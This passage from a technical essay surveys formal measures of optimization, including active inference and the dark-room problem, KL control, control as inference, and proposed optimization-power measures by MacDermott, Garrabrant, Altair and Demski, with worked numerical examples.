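- average description length = KL(Q‖P̃) + H(O)
- expected free energy = KL(Q‖P̃) + H(O | X)

Minimizing description length therefore penalizes all variety in the observations, while minimizing expected free energy penalizes only the variety that the hidden state does not explain. Writers on active inference call the divergence "risk" and H(O | X) "ambiguity". A third option is to minimize the divergence alone, without penalizing variety at all. For the watchman, the three quantities in bits are:

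| Plan | Description length | Expected free energy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the hut | 1.32 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| Go out on a clear night | 1.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Go out in fog | 1.74 | 1.46 | 0.74 |

*Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization*, by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, proposes that perception and action share the aim of matching a target distribution. On this account, an agent that minimizes only the divergence occupies a wider range of situations than an active inference agent when some parts of its environment are noisier than others. A watchman who minimizes only the divergence goes out even in fog so thick that he can only guess the side, because what he thinks he sees still varies roughly as he prefers. The paper adds that one can recover expected free energy by including the entropy of the inputs in the target.

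Millidge and colleagues use the divergence to explain probability matching, a seemingly irrational habit in choice experiments. If one option pays off 90% of the time and the other 10%, people often choose the second about 10% of the time. Always choosing the better option wins 90% of the time, while a 90:10 mixture wins only 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. An agent that minimizes the divergence from a 90:10 target would choose this mixture. The explanation relies on the strong assumption that people's desired distribution has the same proportions as the payoffs.

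Some versions of the information term do not reward exploration. *Deconstructing deep active inference* examined one that averages log P(x | o) − log Q(x | π), with P(x | o) calculated from a prior fixed in advance instead of the agent's beliefs under the plan. If the observations give no information about the state, the term reduces to −KL(Q(x | π)‖P(x)). If the prior gives probability 0.9 to being in the hut and 0.1 to being outside, a plan certain to lead to the hut scores −0.15 bits and one certain to lead outside scores −3.32 bits. An agent that maximizes this "epistemic value" therefore goes to the hut, the more familiar place.

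### The dark room

In his review of Wentworth's post, Leon Lang asked why people who were only trying to predict the world wouldn't sit in a dark room where nothing happens. Critics of Friston had long raised this objection, known as the dark-room problem. A dark, silent room produces the same sensation at every moment, so it seems ideal for an agent that wants to avoid surprise.

Friston's reply distinguishes H(s), the entropy of the sensations, from H(s | m), their average surprise under the agent's model. Despite the notation, H(s | m) is a cross-entropy. Suppose an animal's model gives darkness a probability of 1/1,024 and each of eight woodland sights a probability of 1/16. The dark room has zero entropy but an average surprise of 10 bits. A wood where the eight sights are equally frequent has an entropy of 3 bits but an average surprise of only 4 bits, so the animal leaves the room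 for the wood.

*Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* therefore calls the dark room problem a misapprehension about the word "surprise". The prior beliefs that define surprise can be learned or can come from natural selection, as an aversion to dehydration does. In the discussion of *God help us, let's try to understand Friston on free energy*, a reader quotes an early paper on active inference that accepted the dark room as "a nice description of going to bed", but only for a limited time.

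In Wentworth's terms, staying in the dark room removes the entropy but leaves a large KL divergence from M2. The reply therefore works the same way as choosing M2 by hand, because the animal leaves the room only if someone, or evolution, has already given darkness a long codeword.

Christopher Thornton pressed this point in the 2012 dialogue with four imaginary camera robots that film football matches. All four minimize surprise, but they assign probabilities differently. When a pink blob appears in a corner of the picture, each does something else:

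- One expects the picture to come from solid objects under ordinary light. It moves about to get a sharper view and crashes into a barrier.
- One finds pictures made only of blobs the least surprising, so it does nothing.
- One expects neighbouring pixels to differ, so it wanders around the stadium until it finds a tartan flag.
- One understands football and recognizes the blob as a pink elephant on the pitch. It flees.

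Friston answered that only one such model would have the lowest average free energy in a given environment, and that evolution or a designer would select it. Andy Clark, the philosopher in the dialogue, objected that one must first choose an environment and a period to average over, and that many species live in the same wood. Friston conceded that minimizing surprise is a tautology by itself, since agents that frequent unsurprising states are often in those states. He said the theory's content lies in how free energy makes this possible, for instance in explaining why animals must perceive.

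### Goals disguised as predictions

Sun and Firestone, in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), presented the reply as a dilemma. The claim that people leave dark rooms because they predict that they won't stay may be false, since few people seem to make such predictions. Or it may be trivially true, since one can explain any behaviour by saying that the person predicted it. They compared the claim to the psychologist B. F. Skinner's explanation that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing. The linguist Noam Chomsky had objected that the word "reinforcement", used this way, explains nothing.

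Hunger doesn't explain why the agent would leave the dark room either. In *What do predictive coders want?*, Klein argued that the proposed solutions are either empirically inadequate or computationally intractable. Sun and Firestone report his point that a person lying in the dark can predict quite accurately that he will get hungrier and then die. For hunger to make him act, he must predict that he will be fed and not simply revise that prediction when he isn't. But people on hunger strike do revise their predictions about eating.

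In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark replied that agents hold some optimistic predictions with high confidence, such as that their blood sugar will be adequate even during a famine, and act to make them true. An agent's confidence in a prediction determines whether it changes the world or the prediction, and experience can change that confidence. A child who thinks of herself as gifted at mathematics and then does badly may stop treating being good at it as a goal and start treating it as an ordinary belief she can revise. Van de Cruys and colleagues saw no essential difference between goals and predictions, and claimed that the theory makes testable predictions once an organism's initial expectations are specified.

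In their rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone imagined a room where a drip and a thermostat keep every bodily function in its expected range. People would still leave the room. Optimistic predictions could explain this if they covered hikes and friends as well as bodily functions. But a prediction is optimistic only relative to what someone wants, so the theory would rely on the desires it was meant to replace.

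They also described a person who expects to drink too much on a night out and asks friends to stop him. If predictions drive action, his expectation should make him drink more, and his friends' expectation should make them encourage him. Wentworth's formulation doesn't have this problem because M1 contains the forecast (heavy drinking) and M2 contains the wish (sobriety). The formula for expected free energy can also separate them, as Q and P̃. But a theory that separates them has two kinds of state again, like the beliefs and desires of ordinary psychology.

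Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) argued instead, in *Curious Inferences*, that leaving the room increases surprise now but reduces it in the long run, so an agent that minimizes expected free energy leaves out of curiosity. Sun and Firestone asked how long the long run is, and what a terminally ill person could gain in predictive skill from a last holiday. Curiosity also explains why the watchman first goes outside but not why he would stay there, since only his preferences can keep him outside after he knows where the lumber is.

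Not all of Friston's defenders accept the appeal to optimism. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* objects that an animal whose normal habitat is dark would enter the dark room for the same reason other animals leave it, and that seeking out uninteresting states is not optimistic. The paper still describes the original problem as easy to dismiss, because surprise is relative to a model.

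The charge of triviality is more serious for active inference than for Wentworth's definition of optimization, which can take M2 as given. Active inference is a theory of why animals act as they do, so it has to explain where their preferences come from.

### KL control and the regularized optimum

In KL control, a framework from control theory that Emanuel Todorov and Bert Kappen developed in the 2000s, the controller directly chooses the probabilities of the system's next state. It minimizes a penalty for bad states plus the KL divergence of its chosen probabilities from those the system would have if nobody steered it. The divergence is zero for a boat that drifts with the current and large for one that holds a course the current would rarely produce.

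For a single choice, let p0 be the baseline distribution, u(x) the utility of state x, and β the price in utils of one bit of divergence. The controller picks the distribution p that maximizes

F(p) = Σ p(x) u(x) − β KL(p‖p0)

To find the optimum, define

p*(x) = p0(x) 2^(u(x)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ p0(x) 2^(u(x)/β)

Taking logarithms gives u(x) = β [log2 (p*(x)/p0(x)) + log2 Z]. We can substitute this for u(x) in F(p). The terms with p0 cancel, leaving

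F(p) = β log2 Z − β KL(p‖p*)

The divergence is zero when p = p* and positive otherwise, so p* is the only optimum. The best achievable value is β log2 Z. Ortega and Braun derive the same result in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (2012), but their β is the reciprocal of the one used here.

For the building site, let the utility of each state again be minus its code length (−1, −2, −3 and −3). If the baseline makes the four states equally probable and β = 1, the weights p0(x) 2^u(x) are 1/8, 1/16, 1/32 and 1/32. Dividing them by their sum, Z = 1/4, gives the optimal probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which are those of the goal model.

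| Distribution over the four states | Expected utility | KL from baseline | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally probable | −2.25 | 0 | −2.25 |
| The same as M2 | −1.75 | 0.25 | −2 |
| Certainly finished | −1 | 2 | −3 |

With the penalty, the builders make the site look like M2, as Wentworth wanted to say, rather than making the finished house certain, and they do so without added variables. When the four baseline states are equally probable, KL(p‖p0) is 2 − H(p), so at β = 1 the penalty cancels the entropy in Wentworth's decomposition and leaves only the KL divergence from M2 plus a constant.

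The match with M2 depends on both the baseline and β, the weight of the penalty for departing from it. Suppose that under the baseline, the undisturbed site has lumber on the left with probability 0.7 and is in each other state with probability 0.1. At β = 1, the optimum gives the finished house probability 0.29 and leaves lumber on the left half the time. At β = 0.1, where the penalty is smaller, the finished house gets probability 0.999. As β grows, the optimum approaches the baseline.

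Over many steps, the controller can work backward from the end. Let V(x) be the best value achievable from state x, and z(x) = 2^(V(x)/β). Then

z(x) = 2^(u(x)/β) Σ p0(x′ | x) z(x′)

where x′ is the next state. This equation is linear in z, so ordinary matrix methods can solve it, although the original problem requires choosing a whole distribution at every state.

### Limited search and caution

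Ortega and Braun interpret the penalty as the effort of finding a good option. On this view, choices look random because the search stops early, even if the world is deterministic. Calculating the best stopping point would be harder than finding the best option, so they suppose that the agent searches at random until its resources run out, and an observer describes the result.

Suppose a builder draws plans at random, each equally likely to lead to any of the four states, and keeps the one that leads to the state with the shortest description. The average description length is 2.25 bits with one draw, 1.81 with two, 1.55 with three and 1.38 with four. The second draw therefore saves 0.44 bits, the third 0.27 and the fourth 0.17. If each draw reduces his utility by the equivalent of 0.2 bits, he should stop after three. In their framework, the reciprocal of β plays a role like the number of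 draws.

They also apply the formula to events the agent does not control, with a separate parameter that can be negative. A lottery with probabilities p0(x) then has the value

V = (1/a) log2 Σ p0(x) 2^(a·u(x))

The builders' better plan has a 0.9 chance of a finished house and a 0.1 chance of lumber. As a approaches 0, the plan's value approaches its expected utility, −1.2. At a = −1 the value is −1.38, at a = −5 it is −2.34, and as a goes to minus infinity it approaches −3, the utility of the worst outcome. The cautious builder from the previous section, whose preferences no expected utility can represent, values plans by this last limit. Control theorists call his rule robust control.

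### Control as inference

In control as inference, an agent infers which actions it would probably have taken, given that it succeeded. Suppose the probability of success in state x is 2^u(x), for example 1/2 for a finished house and 1/8 for lumber. If each action leads to a single state with certainty, then by Bayes' rule, the probability of an action given success is proportional to its prior probability times 2^u(x), where x is the state it leads to. This is the regularized optimum p* with β = 1 and the prior over actions as the baseline. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) traces this use of exponentiated rewards to Todorov's 2009 work.

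*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) relates this to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for keeping its actions varied. The two are exactly equivalent when the results of actions are certain. When the results are uncertain, maximum-entropy reinforcement learning is instead equivalent to variational inference, which finds the best approximation to the Bayesian answer within a restricted set of distributions.

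A small example shows why uncertainty matters. A safe plan always gives a half-built house, with utility −2 and a 0.25 chance of success. A gamble gives a finished house with probability 0.4 and lumber otherwise. Its expected utility is lower, −2.2, but its chance of success is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.125 = 0.275. If both plans are equally probable beforehand, conditioning on success favours the gamble by 11 to 10, because conditioning also raises the probability that the gamble gives a finished house. If the approximation must leave the world's probabilities unchanged, each plan's weight is 2 to the power of its expected utility, and the safe plan gets a probability of 0.53.

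Millidge and colleagues place the control-as-inference framework among the methods that maximize expected utility, and KL control among those that match a distribution. Rewarding varied actions produces only random exploration, so the watchman would sometimes leave his hut, but as often in thick fog as on a clear night.

### What each approach optimizes

The approaches give different answers for the building site, even with the same M2. The table covers the case where the baseline states are equally probable, β = 1, actions have deterministic results, and the agent sees the state of the site clearly and can choose any distribution over the four states.

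| Approach | Quantity to minimize | Best distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Wentworth's definition | Cross-entropy with M2 | Finished house for certain |
| Active inference | Cross-entropy minus information gain | M2 |
| Divergence minimization | KL divergence from M2 | M2 |
| KL control | Cross-entropy plus β times the KL divergence from the baseline | M2 |
| Control as inference | Cross-entropy minus entropy of the actions | M2 |

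Active inference agents also need not pick the plan with the lowest expected free energy. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) classifies active inference as a form of planning as inference, in which expected free energy supplies a prior belief about which plan the agent will follow. If we leave out habits and temperature, as the paper does, a plan's probability is proportional to 2^−G(π). On a clear night, the watchman's expected free energy is 0.585 bits lower for going out than for staying in, so he goes out with probability 0.6 and stays in with probability 0.4. These probabilities are again the regularized optimum, with −G in place of utility.

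In the active inference row, a plan that gives the site the probabilities in M2 has an average description length of 1.75 bits, but seeing the result also provides 1.75 bits of information, so its expected free energy is zero. A plan that guarantees a finished house has an expected free energy of 1 bit, because seeing the result provides no information. The agent minimizes expected free energy, so it oddly prefers the first plan, which leaves the lumber unused a quarter of the time. Part of its reward is for resolving uncertainty that its own plan created.

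## 2023: whether the bits measure how much optimization took place

In *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (May 2023), Matt MacDermott, an AI researcher at Imperial College London, and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel asked whether optimization could have a universal unit, as information has had since Shannon. They found that Wentworth's description lengths, though measured in bits, do not provide one. In a follow-up that August, they listed the properties a good measure should have and proved that most of them together lead back to expected utility.

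Both posts compare two distributions over outcomes. The baseline p0 describes what would happen without some action, and p describes what happens with it. U(p) is the expected utility when outcomes come from p.

### Rescaling the utilities rescales the bits

Wentworth's definition requires only that the average description get shorter, but it is natural to treat the number of bits saved as the amount of optimization. The code built from a utility function has an average length of log2 Z − αU(p), so the action saves

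L(p0) − L(p) = α [U(p) − U(p0)]

bits. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel set α to 1 and concluded that each bit saved is simply one util of extra expected utility.

If a house has a 0.5 probability of being finished by winter without a foreman and 0.9 with one, the bits saved by hiring the foreman depend on the scale of the owner's utilities. With utilities of 1 for a finished house and 0 for an unfinished one, their descriptions take 0.585 and 1.585 bits. Hiring the foreman then lowers the average description length from 1.085 to 0.685 bits, a saving of 0.4. With utilities of 10 and 0, the average falls from 5.001 to 1.001 bits, a saving of 4. The saving is ten times larger, although the foreman does the same work and the owner makes the same choices with either pair of utilities.

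One reader of the May post suggested that the scale might be inferred from behaviour, because real systems choose somewhat at random. Suppose the owner, choosing between the two houses, picks the finished one nine times in ten, with probabilities proportional to 2^(αu). Then α times the difference in utility must be log2 9, or 3.17 bits, and the foreman saves 1.27 bits. But this scale depends on how consistently the owner chooses, so an owner who picked the finished house more often would raise the foreman's score even if the building work stayed the same.

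Directly specifying the goal model determines the number of bits, but comparing optimizers with different goal models is still a problem because a more sharply peaked model gives a higher score for the same change in the world.

### The same foreman under three measures

Yudkowsky's measure uses only the ranking of outcomes, so a finished house scores 1 bit and an unfinished one 0 with either pair of utilities. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel scored an action by averaging over its outcomes, which gives the foreman 0.9 bits. The table also includes a measure by the mathematician Scott Garrabrant, which is explained below.

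| Measure | Utilities 1 and 0 | Utilities 10 and 0 | Baseline left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits saved in Wentworth's code | 0.4 | 4 | 0 |
| Yudkowsky's power, averaged | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Garrabrant's measure | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0 |

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel wanted a measure that also reflects how much better one outcome is than another. They thought reaching the second best of three outcomes should count for more if it is almost as good as the best. They tried replacing the probabilities in Yudkowsky's formula with shares of expected utility, counted upward from the worst outcome. For three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 1 and 2, the best one accounts for 2/3 of the total expected utility and scores −log2(2/3) = 0.58 bits.

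They rejected this formula because adding an outcome that never happens changes the score. A very bad impossible outcome raises the best outcome's score, although they wrote that it can make the score arbitrarily low. If we add an impossible outcome worth −98, the other three are worth 98, 99 and 100 above the worst. The best one's share drops to about a third, and its score rises to 1.57 bits, close to the 1.58 bits that Yudkowsky's measure gives. Their objection still holds, because an impossible outcome should not affect the score. The formula also fails for the house. The unfinished house is the worst outcome and contributes nothing to the total, so a finished house supplies all of it and scores 0 bits.

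### Six formal conditions

The August post set out what a measure should do. Six of the conditions are precise:

- **Continuity.** Slight changes in the distributions or the utilities change the score only slightly.
- **Invariance under scaling.** Multiplying all utilities by the same positive number leaves the score the same.
- **Invariance under translation.** Adding the same number to all utilities also leaves it the same.
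- **Zero for no gain.** An action that leaves expected utility unchanged scores zero.
- **Strict monotonicity.** Of two actions, the one with the higher expected utility has the higher score.
- **Convex-linearity.** If a coin toss decides between two actions, the score of the whole procedure is the average of their scores.

Convex-linearity holds exactly when each outcome has a score of its own and an action's score is the average over its outcomes. Entropy is an average of this kind. A further, informal condition was that the measure be "interesting and not weird", meaning that it should give insights that are hard to reach by thinking about utilities directly, and that irrelevant outcomes should not distort it.

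Wentworth's bits satisfy all the formal conditions except invariance under scaling. Yudkowsky's averaged measure satisfies both invariances and convex-linearity but fails the other three. It isn't continuous, for example, because a finished house scores 1 bit if it is even slightly better than an unfinished one, but 0 if the two are equally good.

A reader of the August post questioned the conditions that involve expected utility. Suppose someone who wants to maximize income can either take a menial job or rob a passer-by and get away with it, and the job pays more. Under strict monotonicity, the robbery scores lower, although it may be much harder to carry out. The reply was that one might want to credit only useful optimization. The 2008 dispute was also about effort and results, and a measure that meets the six conditions tracks results.

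### Why the conditions lead back to expected utility

The main theorem of the August post states that a measure satisfies the six conditions only if it is the expectation of a shifted and rescaled version of the utility function. The proof has three steps:

1. By convex-linearity, the score of an action is Σ p(x) v(x), where v(x) is the score for bringing about x with certainty.
2. Since v assigns a number to each outcome, it is itself a utility function. Strict monotonicity and continuity ensure that v and u rank all distributions in the same order. By the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, two such functions differ only by a positive multiplier and a constant, so v(x) = a·u(x) + b.
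3. Leaving the baseline unchanged must score zero, so b = −a·U(p0).

Together these give

OP = a [U(p) − U(p0)]

The multiplier *a* can depend on the baseline and the utility function but not on the action. Doubling every utility must halve *a*, and adding a constant to every utility must leave it unchanged. Once the baseline and utilities are fixed, the only remaining choice is the unit. So a foreman who raises the chance of a finished house from 0.5 to 0.7 must score exactly half as much as one who raises it from 0.5 to 0.9.

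Readers of the May post had already proposed two measures of this form. One divides the gain by the standard deviation of utility under the baseline, which is 0.5 for the house, so the foreman scores 0.8. The other divides the gain by the largest possible gain, also 0.5 here. The first measure has the advantage of being unaffected by impossible outcomes, but it is undefined when the baseline is certain, because the standard deviation is then zero.

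The theorem can't cover an owner who values all outcomes equally, so it needs a small repair. Suppose we shrink utilities of 1 and 0 toward 0 and 0. Invariance under scaling keeps the foreman's score constant as they shrink, but the score has to be zero when both utilities reach 0, which contradicts continuity.

The post's example of a suitable measure also fails for some utility functions. It divides the gain in expected utility by the difference in utility between two outcomes fixed in advance. If these are "finished" and "unfinished", and the owner wants the house unfinished, the foreman lowers expected utility by 0.4 but scores +0.4, because the divisor is −1. Dividing by the difference between the best and worst utilities avoids this.

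MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel called the theorem moderately strong evidence that no interesting measure satisfies the formal conditions. The theorem can't prove this, because a cleverly chosen multiplier might still be informative.

### A natural zero for utility

Alex Altair, who works on the theory of agency, had tentatively proposed a different measure in *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* (2012). He defined optimization power as the rate at which expected utility changes, divided by the absolute value of expected utility, so that constant power would make expected utility grow exponentially, as positive feedback does.

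For two fixed distributions, the corresponding formula is [U(p) − U(p0)]/|U(p0)|. Its value doesn't change if all utilities are multiplied by the same positive number, but it can change if the same number is added to them all. The foreman scores 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 with utilities of 1 and 0, and also 0.8 with 10 and 0. Adding 10 to the original utilities, which makes them 11 and 10, lowers his score to 0.4/10.5 ≈ 0.04.

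Altair defended this by arguing that utility has a natural zero, the point at which an optimizer has no resources and can do nothing. But if an owner loses all his money, someone else may still finish his house, so having no resources doesn't correspond to any particular level of utility. One commenter preferred the plain rate of change of expected utility and thought exponential growth should require growing power. The later LessWrong post *What is optimization power, formally?* called Altair's attempt promising but inconclusive.

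### Garrabrant's least disturbance

Garrabrant suggested giving up convex-linearity. His measure starts from a notion of disturbance that doesn't depend on anyone's goals, namely how far an action moves the world from its baseline. An action's score is the smallest disturbance that would have achieved a result at least as good:

OP = min KL(p0‖p′), over all p′ with U(p′) ≥ U(p)

In the house example, p′ must give a finished house a probability of at least 0.9. The closest such distribution to the baseline is (0.9, 0.1), so the score is ½ log2(0.5/0.9) + ½ log2(0.5/0.1) = 0.74 bits. Because the score is the minimum, changes that are irrelevant to the goal don't raise it. A foreman who also has the fence repainted, which the owner doesn't care about, changes the world more but gets the same score.

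The formula gives zero for any action that lowers expected utility. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel extended it by giving such an action a negative score, equal in size to the least disturbance that would make the world as good as the baseline again. Undoing an action then cancels its score exactly. If a bad foreman lowers the chance of a finished house from a baseline of 0.9 to 0.5, he scores −0.74 bits.

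Without convex-linearity, single outcomes no longer have scores that can be averaged. A foreman who raises the chance of a finished house to 0.7 scores 0.13 bits. If the owner tosses a coin to choose between him and the foreman who scores 0.74 bits, the chance of a finished house is 0.8. That chance scores 0.32 bits, although the two foremen's scores average 0.43.

Under this measure, a 0.99 chance of success scores 2.33 bits, a 0.999 chance scores 3.98, and certainty scores infinitely many, because KL(p0‖p′) is infinite when p′ rules out something that p0 allows. Reversing the order of the divergence would give the original foreman 0.53 bits and certain success 1 bit, the same as Yudkowsky's score for a finished house. The closest distribution would then usually be one of the optimal distributions from KL control. But the reversed score isn't continuous in the utilities. When an action makes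 the best outcome certain, its score jumps as soon as another outcome becomes equally good.

The August post suggested, as a direction for later work, that scores should add up over a sequence of changes. Garrabrant's don't. Going from 0.5 to 0.7 scores 0.13 bits and going from 0.7 to 0.9 scores 0.22, a total of 0.35, but going from 0.5 to 0.9 in one step scores 0.74. The foreman's total therefore depends on how often someone measures the change. The bits saved in Wentworth's code do add up, at 0.2 for each stage and 0.4 for the whole change.

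### A higher score for a worse gamble

Yudkowsky's measure can also rank two actions in the opposite order from their expected utilities. The August post proves this with three outcomes with utilities 0, 3 and 4, say no house, a small house and a large house. The three are equally likely under the baseline. Plan A guarantees the small house, and plan B gives a 50% chance of no house and a 50% chance of the large one.

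| | Expected utility | Yudkowsky's power, averaged | Garrabrant's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.33 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Plan A | 3 | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| Plan B | 2 | 0.79 | −0.02 |

The large house scores 1.58 bits on Yudkowsky's measure and the small one 0.58, although the large one is worth just a third more. Plan B reaches the large house half the time, which is enough for it to score higher than Plan A, which scores lower than the baseline.

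Plan A scores 0.14 bits on Garrabrant's measure because the distribution (1/6, 1/3, 1/2) has the same expected utility and is much closer to the baseline. Plan A itself is infinitely far from the baseline because it rules out two of the three outcomes.

### Altair's view that an ordering is enough

By 2023 Altair no longer thought that measuring optimization required utilities. In *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023), he defined optimization as the movement of a system's state up an ordering, and he said this ordering was "emphatically not a utility function". Utilities are needed only for choosing between gambles, which a ball rolling downhill doesn't do. Altair considered agents that maximize utility a special kind of optimizer with additional structure.

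His measure, "relative optimization", is the difference between the Yudkowsky scores of two states. With eight equally likely states, moving from the fourth best to the second best is 1 bit of optimization. Unlike Yudkowsky's original formula, this measure gives zero to a system that stays in the same state. Its values for successive steps also add up to the value for the whole change.

The number of bits a step adds depends on how rare the states above it are. If we toss three coins and want as many heads as possible, no heads scores 0 bits, one scores 0.19, two score 1 and three score 3. Turning over the last tail therefore adds 2 bits, more than ten times as many as turning over the first.

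The example with plans A and B doesn't count against this view, because Altair considered only deterministic systems. That restriction is a drawback because people usually have to judge optimizers whose results are uncertain. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) argues that an ordering alone isn't enough to compare an agent that reaches the best or the third-best state with equal probability and another that reaches either the second best or the fourth best.

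This claim is slightly too strong. If the second agent's chances are also even, the first is at least as likely to reach any given level, so the ordering is enough to compare them. But they can't be compared from the ordering alone if the second agent reaches the second-best state nine times in ten.

Averaging Altair's bits gives a way to compare two agents. With eight equally likely states, the first agent averages 2.21 bits and the second 1.9. But this uses the bits as utilities, and their values depend on the baseline probabilities. If the states keep the same order but the baseline probabilities of the four best are 1/4, 1/32, 7/32 and 1/4, the first agent averages 1.5 bits and the second 1.69, so the second now scores higher.

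*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* concludes that measuring optimization under uncertainty turns into maximizing a numerical value. Dovetail, a research group that also defines optimization by orderings, partly agrees. Its page *Order-theoretic optimization* says that an ordering shows whether a system is moving up the ordering, but that comparing how strongly two systems optimize usually requires a probability measure or even a utility function.

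### What would have happened without the agent

Every measure so far, except a plain ordering, needs a baseline. Altair raised a problem with this in 2012, when he asked what the world "in the absence of" an optimizer is supposed to be. The optimizer's matter might be missing, or present but inactive, or the optimizer might never have existed. The question is manageable for an AI in a box but much harder for evolution or a forest fire.

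One commenter proposed a baseline in which random noise replaces the optimizer's output. For a person, this would mean random signals down the spinal cord, so a paralysed person would lose no credit for being unable to raise an arm. Altair objected that forest fires have no clear outputs, that giving all outputs equal weight needs a justification, and that random outputs can be very destructive. A car with random steering, for example, hits things. Suppose it escapes damage one time in 64. A driver who leaves the car parked then scores 6 bits for keeping it undamaged, but would score zero if the baseline were a parked car.

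*Meaning & Agency* (Demski, 2023) develops this difficulty with an example from Yudkowsky. A friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict any of the turns, but you can predict that you will arrive. To measure the friend's optimization power, we would compare the result with where random turns at each intersection would lead. But nobody in the car believes that the friend turns at random, so this baseline isn't anyone's actual forecast. To construct it, you have to forget that the friend is trying to reach the airport but keep everything else you know.

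The choice makes a large difference. Suppose there are ten intersections with three possible turns at each, and only one route leads to the airport:

| Baseline | Chance of arriving | Score for arriving |
|---|---|---|
| Random turns | 1 in 59,049 | 15.85 bits |
| A typical driver | 0.95 | 0.07 bits |
| Your actual forecast | 0.99 | 0.01 bits |

Demski suspected that a general procedure for building the baseline would need an "agency detector" to decide what to forget. If so, one could use Yudkowsky's measure to check whether something already singled out is an agent, but not to find agents.

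Altair replied that people can quite easily imagine the world without an optimizer and get meaningful results. To judge a friend's competence, he imagines a typical person in the same situation. For a more general baseline, he proposed averaging over every course the system could take. The average would include the optimizer's own course, but there would be so many others that it would have little effect. Demski doubted that any satisfying mathematical version could avoid an agency detector. Altair accepted that his average needs a measure over the possible courses, and said that optimization has meaning only relative to some expectation.

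That reply largely concedes that the number of bits depends on the observer, but it shows why the number can still be useful. Two people who agree on how a typical driver behaves can compare the numbers they get for their friends, though not with the numbers from someone who assumes random turns.

In Demski's own account of agency, an observer perceives agency when something does better than the observer could. Altair objected that children are clearly agents, even though he does everything more competently than they do. Demski answered that children often surprise him in pursuit of their goals, and that one can detect weaker agents by judging them from the viewpoint of an observer with less time and information.

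### Whether full knowledge removes optimization

Garrett Baker, a reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, raised another objection to baselines. If optimization is measured by how surprising a result is, then learning how an optimizer works makes its results less surprising, so they seem less optimized, and someone who knew everything would not see anything as an optimizer.

Altair answered that the surprise is conditional on there being no optimizer, whatever the observer really believes. He also said that optimization is defined as movement up an ordering, and that the bits only measure how much of it took place, just as length measures an object without defining what an object is.

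In his draft, he still accepts that the observer's knowledge matters. He imagines space probes landing all over a planet hidden by clouds and then rolling together into clusters. The clusters would surprise someone who pictured level ground, but not someone with a map of the craters.

MacDermott replied to Baker with the example of a robot that tidies a room. If he thinks the room would have only a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot, the robot scores 11 bits by tidying it. This score doesn't depend on uncertainty about the robot. More knowledge can increase the score. If he becomes more confident that the room would stay untidy without the robot and lowers the chance to 1 in 4,096, the score rises to 12 bits.

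So Baker's conclusion doesn't follow, but complete knowledge does make the scale useless. Someone who was certain that the room would stay untidy without the robot would have to give the robot infinitely many bits, and someone who was certain that it would become tidy anyway would give it none. A finite score above zero requires some uncertainty about what would happen to the room without the robot.

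Another reader objected that a quantity in the world shouldn't depend on an imagined alternative. MacDermott suggested running a controlled experiment on the same messy room with and without the robot, which would replace beliefs with observed frequencies. But distinguishing a chance of 1 in 2,048 from zero would take thousands of runs without the robot, and the experimenter would have to decide what may vary between them. If every run is exactly the same, the frequency is 0 or 1, and the score is again infinite or zero.

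Even a well-chosen baseline can give the wrong answer when there is a backup. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Daniel Filan describes a game in which someone else, Shin, could play for your side. A reader replied that if you truly wanted your side to win, not letting Shin play was a failure to optimize. That reply doesn't help with the tidying robot. Suppose a cleaner would tidy the room if the robot were absent, and would succeed 99% of the time. The robot's score falls from 11 bits to 0.01, though it does the same work as before. The score measures the difference the robot makes, which isn't always the same as the optimization it carries out.

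### Measuring goals by prediction

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) proposed a measure that avoids the arbitrary scale and doesn't require imagining the world without the agent. The score is how much better we can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a given utility function, though imperfectly, than by assuming that all its options are equally likely.

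Suppose a foreman repeatedly chooses between a plan that will finish the house and one that won't, and picks the better plan nine times in ten. The model of an imperfect optimizer gives each option a probability proportional to 2^(αu), where u is the option's utility and α is set to whatever value predicts the choices best. In this case, the best α gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Describing each choice then takes 0.47 bits on average, compared with 1 bit if both plans are equally likely, so the score is 0.53 bits. Changing the utilities from 1 and 0 to 10 and 0 makes the best α a tenth as large and leaves the score the same. The score ranges from zero for a foreman who picks at random to 1 bit for one who always picks the better plan.

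Someone still has to say which events are the foreman's decisions and list his options, so the measure can't replace Demski's agency detector. The score also depends on how the options are listed. If we list three ways of leaving the house unfinished instead of one, and the foreman's mistakes are spread equally among them, his score rises from 0.53 to 1.37 bits, even though he finishes the house just as often.

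## 2022 to 2026: what a shorter description costs in knowledge and in heat

Between 2022 and 2026, several researchers in the theory of agency tried to prove how many bits an optimizer must know about a system for each bit of optimization it performs. Builders, for example, have to find scattered lumber before they can turn it into a house. One starting point was a 2004 theorem by the physicists Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd. It limits how far a system's entropy can fall, but entropy is only one of the two terms in Wentworth's average description length.

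### The Touchette-Lloyd theorem

The theorem concerns a single step. A system starts in state X, a policy picks an action A, and the two together determine the next state Y, possibly with some randomness. A **blind policy** picks A without regard to X, so the mutual information I(X; A) is zero. For any policy,

H(X) − H(Y) ≤ B + I(X; A)

where B is the largest fall in entropy that any blind policy can produce from any starting distribution. If the entropy falls by more than B, the action must have at least that many extra bits of mutual information with the state.

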